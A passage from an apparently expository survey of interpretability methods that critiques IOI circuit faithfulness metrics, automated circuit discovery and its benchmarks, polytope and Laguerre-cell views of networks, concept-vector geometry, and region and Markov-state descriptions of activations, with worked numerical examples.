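|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
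| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Indirect object three times, subject twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

On prompts that repeat both names, the circuit does better than the model it is supposed to describe. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way the circuit is tested. The circuit's definition includes token positions, and it connects the duplicate-token heads to the second "John" but not to the second "Mary". The ablation replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, so these heads receive useful information only about John, who is always the wrong answer. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends mostly to John in the isolated circuit, while in the full model it divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

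Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path-patching search on the new prompts. The model used the same 26 heads, with 10 extra edges for the second "Mary" and 10 more for the third. The enlarged circuits recovered just under 80% of the model's logit difference. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The heads did generalise, but the three-step procedure and the original list of edges both gave wrong predictions. The procedure also doesn't depend on the order of the names, yet the model did much better when the indirect object came first in the sentence (2.83 against 1.20), apparently because previous-token head 2.2 favours whichever name appears first.

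### How the ablation changes the score

Even on the original prompts, the figure of 87% depends on how researchers isolate the circuit, as Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads (nodes). This leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including some outside the circuit, such as those from the previous-token heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated all the edges outside the circuit, the average score rose to nearly 150%, meaning that the circuit as described favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does.

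Scores were also lower when the replacement values came from individual prompts (resampling) instead of an average, although for edges the difference was not statistically significant. Averaging over more prompts raised the scores. Scores fell when the researchers ablated components outside the circuit at every token position, without the exceptions that the circuit's definition allows.

Wang and colleagues had found zero ablation noisy, and Miller and his co-authors did not try it on this circuit. They did compare it with resampling on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every input, so resampling it has no effect, but setting it to zero breaks the program. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking position counts as part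 of the task. For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should cover only the choice of name.

An average can also hide large errors. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%, but the scores on the individual prompts are 75% and 1,000%. Miller and his co-authors found a similar spread in the IOI results, with some prompts above 10,000%. Percentages get this large when the model barely prefers either name, so the most extreme ones are not by themselves evidence of a serious failure. But in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) avoided this division by comparing the full output probabilities, and still found ordinary IOI prompts on which the circuit and the model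 behave differently.

### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, even for one narrow task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the patching step with an algorithm called ACDC. A researcher still chooses the task, the altered prompts and the units of the graph, which can be heads and MLPs or something finer. ACDC starts with the whole graph and works from the output back to the input. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces each edge's value with its value on an altered prompt. It then measures how far the output probabilities are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the replacement increases this divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. A higher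 τ gives a smaller circuit because more edges fall below the threshold.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. In an IOI example, every head it returned belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit. ACDC did worse on IOI when it used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, and Conmy and colleagues describe the method as not robust. It also does not identify what the heads it finds do.

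ACDC needs a separate test for every edge. Edge attribution patching, introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates all the effects at once. If a is the value an edge carries and m is the measure of performance, the estimated effect of patching the edge is

(a on the altered prompt − a on the original prompt) · ∂m/∂a.

The method ranks the edges by the size of this number and keeps the top k. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. It can't use the KL divergence from the unmodified model as its measure, because that divergence is at its minimum before any patching, so all its gradients are zero.

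The estimate assumes that m changes in a straight line, which can be badly wrong. If m = max(0, a), and a is −1 on the original prompt and 3 on the altered one, the true effect is 3. But the gradient at −1 is 0, so the estimate is 0. A later version uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two prompts, and would detect most of this effect.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

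In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, using four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured faithfulness f for circuits of many sizes. An f of 0 means the circuit does no better than a fully ablated model, and an f of 1 means it matches the original model. Their main measure of fidelity is the average of |1 − f| over all circuit sizes, from no edges to all edges, so lower is better.

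For IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75, edge attribution patching 0.03, and exact patching of every edge 0.02. The two low scores are good, but a method could get them even if its small circuits failed, because small circuits make up so little of the range of sizes. A method whose circuits failed completely with fewer than 640 of the 32,000 edges (2%) and were perfect with more would also score 0.02.

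In the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, exact patching did worse on IOI than the integrated-gradients methods, scoring 0.49 while they scored 0.02 or better. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are missing. On the hardest science questions, the best score for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.18.

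They also trained a small model to contain a known IOI circuit, to check whether the methods found the right edges. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. The best method scored 0.81 and exact patching only 0.28. Even the best method therefore ranked about one in five of these pairs wrongly, on a task where similar methods closely reproduce GPT-2's behaviour.

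*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in which three teams submitted eight new methods. On GPT-2's IOI task, the best fidelity score was again 0.02. One method that follows whole paths matched this score but did much worse on the same task in Qwen-2.5, scoring 0.57. Another team used repeated samples of the data to estimate each edge's effect, and dropped edges that helped in some samples and hurt in others. This caution is justified, since *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that small changes in the data or settings can lead these methods to very different circuits.

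By 2026, researchers were also asking language models to run interpretability experiments, and the IOI circuit had become so well known that it was a problem for evaluating them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads and cites published work. The answer wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic and lists two induction heads, 6.9 and 5.8, the second of which is one of the less clear-cut ones. An agent that names the right heads may be recalling published work, so rediscovering this circuit is weak evidence that it could find a new one.

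## Polytopes, the regions in which a network is linear

The circuit for choosing a name consists of attention heads and doesn't explain the MLPs, and path expansion can't handle MLPs either. But an MLP that uses ReLU computes a single affine map as long as the same neurons are active. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed describing networks by the regions of activation space in which this map stays the same. These regions are polytopes, shapes with flat sides, though some extend to infinity.

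### Two neurons, four maps

Take a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

The first neuron switches between off and on at the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and the second at x₁ = x₂. These lines cut the plane into four regions. Each region has a spline code, a list with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

| Spline code | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ and x₂ | Output y |
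|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | at most 1 | x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 |
| 10 | above 1 | x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 |
| 01 | at most 1 | x₁ > x₂ | x₂ − x₁ |
| 11 | above 1 | x₁ > x₂ | x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 |

At the point (1, 0.5) both neurons are on, and y = 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5. Halving the input to (0.5, 0.25) keeps its direction but turns the first neuron off, so the map for code 01 applies and y = −0.25. Whether the direction (1, 0.5) raises or lowers y therefore depends on how far along it the input lies. Something similar happens in real networks. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations that a picture of a cougar produced in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, the network's output changed to "cheetah".

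A second layer divides the regions further, and its boundaries can bend. Suppose a third neuron computes ReLU(y − 1). Its boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 in region 10 and x₁ + 3x₂ = 3 in region 11, and the two pieces meet at (0.75, 0.75). In the other two regions y never rises above zero, so the neuron stays off. This makes six regions, although three neurons have eight conceivable codes. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) cites a proof that the codes that occur match the regions one to one.

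The codes of two regions that share a boundary differ in a single neuron. Crossing from 01 to 11, for example, adds only the first neuron's contribution, 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), to the output. Black and colleagues therefore expect regions with similar codes to have similar maps, as long as no single neuron has unusually large weights. They measure the similarity of two codes by their Hamming distance, the number of neurons on which they differ. They consider a group of neighbouring polytopes to be the unit of meaning in a network, and one polytope alone to be too small to be a feature.

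### Do the regions follow meaning?

This geometry holds for any ReLU network, including an untrained one. To find out whether it is related to what a network has learned, Black and colleagues tested three predictions on InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small.

They first predicted that a polysemantic direction passes through several regions that each have one meaning. To find such regions, they ran a standard clustering algorithm on activations from both models and looked at the images or passages in each cluster. Most clusters had a single recognisable subject, such as one kind of animal, DNA strings or a particular emotion. Clustering the spline codes also worked, which is more surprising because a code records only whether each neuron is on, not how strongly. Some clusters of GPT-2 codes grouped "http" with "https", and others grouped references to figures and tables, decimal points, or phrases about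 spans of time.

These clusters show that small regions often have one meaning, as one would expect of any network that treats similar inputs similarly. They don't show that the different meanings of a polysemantic direction lie in different regions. Black and colleagues came closest to testing this when they extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2 small and compared them with clusters of codes. The directions were largely monosemantic, so they kept one meaning across many polytopes. But the comparison covered only the activations most similar to each direction, and a direction could still mean something else at lower strengths.

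The second prediction was that a trained network places more boundaries between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class. Images of different classes also lie further apart, so Black and colleagues measured the density of boundaries by dividing the Hamming distance between two images' codes by the ordinary distance between their activations. In the trained InceptionV1, this density was higher between classes than within them. The difference was small but statistically significant (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶). It grew towards the output, where activations carry more information about the class, and did not appear in an untrained network. When Black and colleagues moved gradually from one image's activations to another's, they saw only a weak trend in the same direction. *On polytopes*, a forum post, describes a related finding by other researchers that boundaries concentrate around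 the training inputs early in training and near the borders between classes later.

Finally, they predicted that boundaries mark how far a direction keeps its meaning. If so, stretching or shrinking an activation vector should change the predicted class mainly where the vector crosses many boundaries. The evidence supported this for shrinking but not for stretching. As a vector in InceptionV1 shrank, it passed through a dense shell of boundaries about halfway to the origin. They found this shell in every direction they tried, including random ones, but not in an untrained network. As a vector grew, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the class still often changed.

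The two-neuron example suggests why. Along the direction (1, 0.5), the first neuron switches on at two-thirds of the distance from the origin to the point, but y becomes positive only at four-fifths, inside region 11. The map there contains the constant −2, so y is not proportional to the length of the input. Similarly, each class score of a deep ReLU network is a straight-line function of the input's scale between boundaries, and two such lines can cross anywhere.

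### Are directions enough?

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted that transformers could make much use of such effects. Most transformers normalise the residual stream before each MLP, which rescales (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25) to the same vector. This preserves directions, but it might disrupt a feature that depends on being in one polytope, because the scaling factor depends on everything else in the stream. Nanda suggested that this would push models towards using meaningful directions.

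Black and colleagues agreed that this was reasonable, and replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If every boundary passes through the origin, scaling a vector never takes it across one, so the polytopes are cones, which are in effect sets of directions. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) describes this case, which includes all ReLU networks without biases. But Black and colleagues argued that each layer would still be nonlinear, and that an explanation has to account for that somewhere.

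Nanda answered that the study of directions assumes that the activations before and after a nonlinearity consist of meaningful directions, and that it never assumed linear layers. The nonlinearity turns the first set of directions into the second, and the circuit is the explanation of how it does so. A linear map could not do this, since it only recombines the directions it receives. Nanda's example was an analysis of a network that had learned modular addition.

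The two-neuron network can illustrate both positions. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two features, each either absent (0) or present (1). The first alone gives y = −1, the second alone gives 0, and both together give 2, so their effects are not additive. But we can explain this without the four regions. On these inputs, h₁ is active only when both features are present, and h₂ is active only when the first is present without the second. The output is 2 when h₁ is active and −1 when h₂ is active.

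Black and colleagues doubt that such labels will be enough when thousands of features overlap in superposition. Each combination of active features then causes different interference, which pushes different neurons over their thresholds. Even a complete list of feature directions would not predict which neurons, so one has to run the network to find out. They concede that the list could predict them if interference is negligible on the inputs the network receives. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much interference occurs on real data, which neither the clusters nor the boundary counts measured. Beren Millidge, one of the paper's co-authors, later leaned towards the other side, arguing in *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* that features inside networks behave almost linearly, while calling the argument "pretty speculative".

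### What the regions cost

A complete list of regions and their maps would describe a ReLU network with perfect fidelity, but the list is far too long. Ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions. In a network whose hidden layers are all wider than the input, the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with both the number of inputs and the number of layers, according to Gaines and Bi.

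These are theoretical limits, and a trained network might use only a few of its regions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) counts the regions that inputs reached in a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters. The model reads sequences of three kinds of brackets and tracks how deeply they are nested. Each MLP has 256 neurons and no biases, so its regions are cones. Over 220,738 input samples, the first MLP produced 67,313 different activation patterns and the second produced 145,834, which is more than four for each of the second MLP's 32,768 weights. A pattern in the second MLP covers 1.5 samples on average, so working out the affine map for one region would explain one or two inputs.

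Most of these boundaries may have little effect on the output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". They moved the residual stream vector at the last position, after the first layer, in steps from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. In Qwen2-0.5B, the output barely changed at first, then changed abruptly, then barely changed again, as if the vector had crossed a single boundary. Yet in the last layer alone, hundreds or thousands of MLP gates, which play the on-off role in this model, had changed sign between the two ends.

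For pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed gradually, which Janiak and colleagues interpret as movement inside one stable region. Randomly initialised models had no such jumps, and the jumps became sharper with training and model size. The evidence on region size is indirect, and Gemma models were an exception to the general pattern, but the results fit the idea that meaningful regions contain very many polytopes. *REALM* (2026) likewise merges the cells of a ReLU network into a few larger regimes before fitting a simple model to each. Exact regions can still be useful in smaller networks. For instance, *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses the linear inequalities that define them to explain ReLU networks such as control policies.

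A second problem, which merging polytopes doesn't solve, is that regions have no parts that one can understand separately. If a text can have or lack each of ten independent properties, ten directions are enough to describe it, but there are 1,024 combinations, and each could need its own region. Black and colleagues compare clustering to a list of features of which only one can be active at a time. They suggest looking instead for directions in the space of spline codes, meaning groups of neurons that tend to switch together. They expect these groups to interact, so adding them up would not always work. They say they're "not sure" whether the gains outweigh the drawbacks.

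Transformers also contain operations that are not piecewise linear. In attention, the weights depend on the activations and also multiply them, so the output is not affine even where no neuron changes state. Attention can still approximate a piecewise-linear operation such as the maximum. Suppose a head attends to two positions with values 1 and 2, and its scores equal the values. The softmax gives an average of 1.73, but if the scores are ten times larger, the result is almost exactly 2. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (Gu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) uses this to construct transformers that approximate networks of maximum operations, and shows that the number of linear regions transformers can express grows exponentially with depth. This result describes what transformers can represent but doesn't help find the regions of a trained model.

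Smooth activation functions blur the boundaries between polytopes. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At x = 0.5, Φ(x) is 0.69 and the output is 0.35, as if the neuron were 69% on. Black and colleagues point to an extension of the theory in which codes contain probabilities and the network applies a weighted mix of affine maps. But the weights change with the input, so no region has one fixed map. The codes in their GPT-2 experiments recorded only whether each neuron was above its threshold, so they do not mark exact affine regions.

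### Laguerre cells: one region per token

The space of final residual stream vectors in a transformer divides into a simpler set of polytopes, each labeled with a token. If z is the final residual stream vector, token j has the logit Wⱼ · z + bⱼ. This is higher than token k's logit when (Wⱼ − Wₖ) · z + bⱼ − bₖ is positive, which means that z lies on one particular side of a flat boundary. The vectors for which token j has the highest logit therefore form a polytope, and the model's most likely next token identifies the polytope that contains z. This holds for any activation function in the MLPs.

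Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, treat these regions as the cells of a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram. An ordinary Voronoi diagram assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. The Laguerre version also gives each centre a weight ν as a head start, so z belongs to the token with the smallest value of

‖z − cⱼ‖² − νⱼ, where cⱼ = Wⱼ/2 and νⱼ = bⱼ + ‖Wⱼ‖²/4.

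Expanding the square gives ‖z‖² − (Wⱼ · z + bⱼ). Since ‖z‖² is the same for every token, the token with the highest logit always has the smallest value. The diagram adds no information to the logits, but Ma and Wolfinger use it to define a concept such as "dog" as a cell, and a category such as "pet" as a union of cells.

In one test, Ma and Wolfinger trained linear classifiers to separate words from two categories. For animals and plants in Microsoft's Phi-2, the error rate was 11.1% with their representation and 12.1% and 14.5% with two earlier ones, a smaller difference than the typical spread between runs. In Gemma-2-2B, one of the earlier representations did better on the same words. When they shuffled the categories, all the methods performed at chance. They credit the weights for the improvement in Phi-2, but their test adds the quantity ‖cⱼ‖² − νⱼ to each centre, which equals −bⱼ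 by the formulas above. This quantity is always zero in models without an output bias, which include most current models.

Ma and Wolfinger also looked for hierarchy with a "domination" score, νⱼ − νₖ − ‖cⱼ − cₖ‖². A positive score means that token j has a higher logit than token k at the centre assigned to k. It is meant to show that cell j contains cell k, as "animal" includes "dog", but cells don't overlap, so one can't contain another. They tested whether a category's name scored higher for each member than it did on average for random words. In Phi-2 this held for 59 to 88% of members across four categories, compared with 42 to 56% for an earlier method. In the much smaller Pythia-70M the range was 45 to 92%, and the lowest figure was below the random baseline. Words related to "animal" that don't name animals could also pass.

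Ma and Wolfinger propose the Geometric Lens to label vectors in earlier layers. It takes the residual stream vector at one position and runs the remaining layers with every head attending only to that position. Fixing the attention weight at 1 makes each head linear, so the rest of a ReLU transformer, apart from normalisation, becomes piecewise linear. For smooth activation functions, they use a piecewise-linear approximation. The label is the token whose cell contains the final vector. However, a linear region can contain vectors with different labels. If the sign of y in the two-neuron network decided between two tokens, region 11 would contain inputs for both.

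Ma and Wolfinger tested the Geometric Lens on prompts that distract the model, such as a description of a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, followed by a question about where the Louvre is. Four models gave the correct city as their top answer at most 19% of the time. The lens recovered it at layer 20 in 6 to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the city, and matched or beat two other lenses in all twelve comparisons. The correct city is therefore often recoverable from the middle of the network even when the model names another. But the lens removes all later attention to other words, so it shows what the remaining layers would do with the vector in isolation rather than what they do in the actual run. Ma and Wolfinger have not yet tested whether moving a vector into another cell changes the model's behaviour as the labels suggest.

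### Polytopes made of concept vectors

The word "polytope" has a second use in this field, unrelated to which neurons are on. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2025) represents each concept as a vector, so that "mammal", "bird" and "fish" become the corners of a shape. The pentagon of feature directions in *Toy Models of Superposition* is another example. Park and colleagues also proved that in their framework a hierarchy produces right angles. For example, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". They confirmed the predicted geometry in Gemma and LLaMA-3 for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

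In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with categories of random, unrelated things. These categories also formed polytopes and had the predicted right angles. So did the animal categories with a random unembedding matrix in place of the trained one. Even the vector for "joy" was perpendicular to vectors for sadness, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

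Part of the explanation is a step called whitening, which rescales the token vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. This makes them as close to perpendicular as the space allows. Suppose a, b and c are perpendicular vectors of length 1 for three unrelated tokens, and an invented category has the vector m = (a + b + c)/3. Then m · (a − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so m and a − m are perpendicular, which is supposed to reveal a hierarchy. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so these angles are only approximately 90 degrees. But in the 2,048 dimensions of the Gemma model, the cosine between two random vectors typically differs from zero by only about 0.02.

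The polytopes are just as easy to get. A few corners span only a few of the dimensions of such a space, so a vector for another concept will almost never fall inside the shape. To show that a model organises a category this way, one would have to find angles closer to 90 degrees than chance produces, or some other property that nonsense categories lack.

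## Clusters of activations as regions and as states

A ReLU network has far too many exact regions to list, and Black and colleagues used clustering to find meaningful groups of them. Clustering needs no exact boundaries, so it also works for the output of attention layers and for networks with smooth activation functions. But clustering alone does not establish whether a cluster is just a part of activation space, such as the part where text about films ends up, or also a state of a machine. Calling it a state is a stronger claim because it includes a prediction about which cluster comes next.

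### Regions with a centre and a few directions

An ordinary cluster reduces an activation to one label and discards everything that distinguishes its members. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, kept some of this detail by using a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model from the 1990s. It assumes that an activation h in region k has the form

h = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

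Here μₖ is the region's centroid, or average position. The columns of Wₖ are a few directions in which activations in this region tend to vary, and z gives the position along each of them. The term ε is noise that is independent in each coordinate. With ten directions per region, the model describes an activation in Llama-3.1-8B by a region and ten numbers instead of 4,096 coordinates.

Each region is a Gaussian cloud with covariance WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is the variance of the noise, so membership depends on the cloud's shape as well as the distance to its centre. Suppose activations had two coordinates, with noise of variance 1 in each. One region has centroid (4, 1) and a single direction, (0, 2). Another has centroid (7, 4) and no directions. The activation (4.5, 4) is 3.0 from the first centroid and 2.5 from the second. But the first region is stretched vertically, so if both regions are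 equally common, the activation belongs to the first with probability about 79%. Within that region, the best estimate of z is 1.2, which reconstructs the activation as (4, 3.4).

The individual columns of Wₖ have no fixed meaning, because rotating them, and rotating z to match, gives the same cloud, just as rotating the residual stream leaves a transformer's outputs unchanged. Shafran and colleagues therefore interpret the whole subspace rather than individual directions in it.

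They trained 12 such mixtures, each on 100 million residual stream vectors. The mixtures had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and covered two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions were broad, such as one for film and television genres, and others were narrow, such as one for the word "National". Moving an activation towards the centroid of the genre region promoted words like "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom", while moving it along one of the region's directions promoted "detective", "espionage" and "spy".

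Using more regions produced more narrow ones. Gemma's regions became mostly narrow, but most of Llama's were still broad with 32,000 regions. The units therefore depend on how many regions a researcher chooses, and the method doesn't identify one number as right for the network. Large topics often cover several regions. When Shafran and colleagues looked at the three nearest neighbours of each of 670 regions, 61% of the regions had at least one neighbour with the same theme and 20% had three.

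### Do the regions matter to the model?

Shafran and colleagues compared their regions with sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. By their measure, interpretable parts made up 96% of a reconstruction from the mixture and 29% of one from an autoencoder. However, they judged interpretability differently for the two methods. For an autoencoder feature, a language model checked whether a ready-made description fitted the context. For a position within a region, people checked whether the nearest activations shared a concept that the farthest ones lacked.

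The reconstructions were about as accurate as one could expect from so few numbers. The autoencoders had lower error than the mixtures with two exceptions in Shafran and colleagues' table, although the paper's text says they had lower error everywhere. In layer 8 of Llama, the mixtures had an error of 0.004 to 0.005 and the autoencoder 0.023. In layer 18 of Gemma, the largest mixture had a slightly lower error than the autoencoder, 4.48 compared with 4.60.

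Shafran and colleagues also ran a more demanding test of whether the regions contain variables that the model uses. They used another part of MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. The task is to find the part of an activation that carries one variable, so that changing this part changes the model's answer accordingly. The four variables are the continent, country and language of a place, and the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in percent. Two of the methods are supervised and learn from labelled examples what to change, which is a set of coordinates for masking and a subspace for DAS.

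| Model and variable | Autoencoder | Mixture | Masking | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
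| Llama, answer position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the autoencoder in every row and beat masking in five of the eight. But Shafran and colleagues fitted new mixtures, with 25 to 250 regions, to the benchmark's own training examples instead of using the large mixtures described above, while the autoencoders were general-purpose ones trained on other text. Both methods used labelled examples to choose which of their parts to change.

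Two further experiments tested how much the result depends on having regions. For continent, language and country in Gemma, the centroids alone did as well as the full mixture, and so did a single factor analyser, which has one centre and no clusters. These variables are so easy to separate that the scores give no evidence for dividing up the space. But for the position of the correct answer, accuracy in Gemma fell from 80% to 39% with the centroids alone and to 35% with a single factor analyser, so this variable required both the regions and the variation inside them.

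Shafran and colleagues also used the centroids to steer the models' writing. They replaced an activation h with (1 − α)h + αμₖ, which moves it part of the way to a centroid, and let the model continue the words "I think that". A language model then rated how well the text matched the region's theme and how fluent it was. The centroids' median score was roughly double the autoencoders' in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at layer 8 of Llama. Text steered with centroids was somewhat less fluent on average. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than either method, as did a supervised method called ReFT-r1. The scores were also low in absolute terms. In a preliminary test on Gemma, the centroids averaged 0.24 out of 2 and the autoencoder averaged 0.195.

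These tests show that moving an activation between regions can change what the model does, but they do not explain how the model computes with the regions. The mixture is fitted only to the activations at one layer, so replacing all the weights after that layer would leave it unchanged. It also fits badly when an activation lies outside the regions seen in training. Describing a computation requires an account of how the network gets from one region to another.

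### When states can be merged

The simplest such account is a Markov chain, a process in which the chances of each next state depend only on the current state. Suppose a chain has three states and these chances of moving between them:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

We can merge A and B into one class, M, because the chain moves to C with probability 0.2 from either of them. The merged chain goes from M to C with probability 0.2 and from C to M with probability 0.6. The merge works even though the chain is much more likely to stay in B than in A, because that difference affects only what happens inside M.

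John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved the general condition, which *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) restates. Merging states into classes is valid if and only if, for every pair of classes, all states in the first have the same total probability of moving to the second. If the condition fails, the merged process has memory for at least some starting distributions (*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, 2026).

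Changing the row for B to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 gives an example of this memory. The chance of leaving M for C is now 0.2 from A but 0.6 from B. Just after the chain arrives from C, it is in A with probability 2/3, so the chance that it returns to C at the next step is 1/3. If it stays in M instead, the chance that it returns at the following step rises to 0.38, because it is now more likely to be in B. Someone who saw only the classes would have to keep track of how long the chain had been in M to work out its chance of leaving.

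The same idea applies to systems that are not random. Let φ be one step of the full system, π the map from each state to its class, and ψ one step of the simplified system. The simplification is exact if

π(φ(x)) = ψ(π(x)) for every state x,

meaning that merging after a step gives the same result as stepping after a merge. Atay and colleagues suggest using the largest gap between the two sides to measure how far an approximate description is from being exact. A quotient, as described in the introduction, meets this condition for every possible next token.

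In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) update the 1990s method of extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks and use it to convert words, for example from "run" to "runs". They cluster a recurrent network's hidden states and record which cluster follows which for each input symbol. If a symbol leads from one cluster to two different ones, they split the cluster to enforce the merging condition, unless the conflict is rare. For Cebuano and Tajik, the resulting machines were as accurate on new words as handwritten ones (86.5% and 93.8%), but for Swahili they reached only 52.6%, against 100% for the handwritten one. Ginn and colleagues wanted accurate machines more than an explanation of the network, so they trained the network with a penalty that encourages it to behave like a finite-state machine.

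It is also more natural to look for states in a recurrent network than in a transformer. A recurrent network computes each hidden state from the previous one and the new symbol, so everything it remembers has to pass through that state. A transformer has no such bottleneck, because attention lets it read from earlier positions directly. Its activations may move from cluster to cluster in a regular way even if no cluster causes the next, as in the transformer from the introduction that computes parity by averaging all the bits at once.

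### Looking for four hidden states

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, looked for such regular movement in transformers he trained on data with a known structure. The data came from hidden Markov models, in which each hidden state of a Markov chain emits a visible symbol at random. He made three versions, each with four states and six symbols, that differed only in how clearly the symbols reveal the state. For instance, the first state emits its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium one and 24% in the hard one.

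He trained five two-layer transformers with 64-dimensional residual streams on each version. Their loss was within about 0.02 nats of the best possible. He then grouped their activations into four clusters, and used the true states in one set of sequences to match each cluster to a state. In other sequences, he counted how often each cluster followed each of the others. The first three columns of numbers below give the error of the resulting transition matrix, measured as its average KL divergence from the true one. Random labels give an error of 0.359.

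| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled clusters | Effect of changing cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.227 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.072 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.002 |

In the easy version, the clusters recovered the transitions fairly well, but so did the clusters of an untrained network, probably because each symbol nearly identifies the state and even random weights pass on some information about which symbol came last. Without the untrained network as a control, the result would have looked like evidence that the network had learned a four-state machine. Training helped only in the medium version, by 0.049 on average. In the hard version, the clusters were no better than random labels.

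Abdullah X also tested whether the previous cluster helps predict the next one when the current cluster is already known. It would not help if the clusters were exact states. In the easy version, knowing the current cluster improved the prediction by 0.104 nats, and knowing the previous one added another 0.011, so merging the activations in each cluster into one state was approximately valid. In the hard version, knowing the current cluster improved the prediction by only 0.0004 nats.

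For the last column of the table, he replaced an activation with one from another sequence, taken from either the same cluster or a different one, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The column shows how much larger the change was when the replacement came from a different cluster. In a related test, he replaced the activation with the centre of a chosen cluster and compared the prediction with the true symbol probabilities for that state. In the easy version, the right centre reduced the error from 0.785 to 0.323, while a wrong one increased it to 0.938. In the hard version, right and wrong centres gave nearly the same error (0.0223 and 0.0228).

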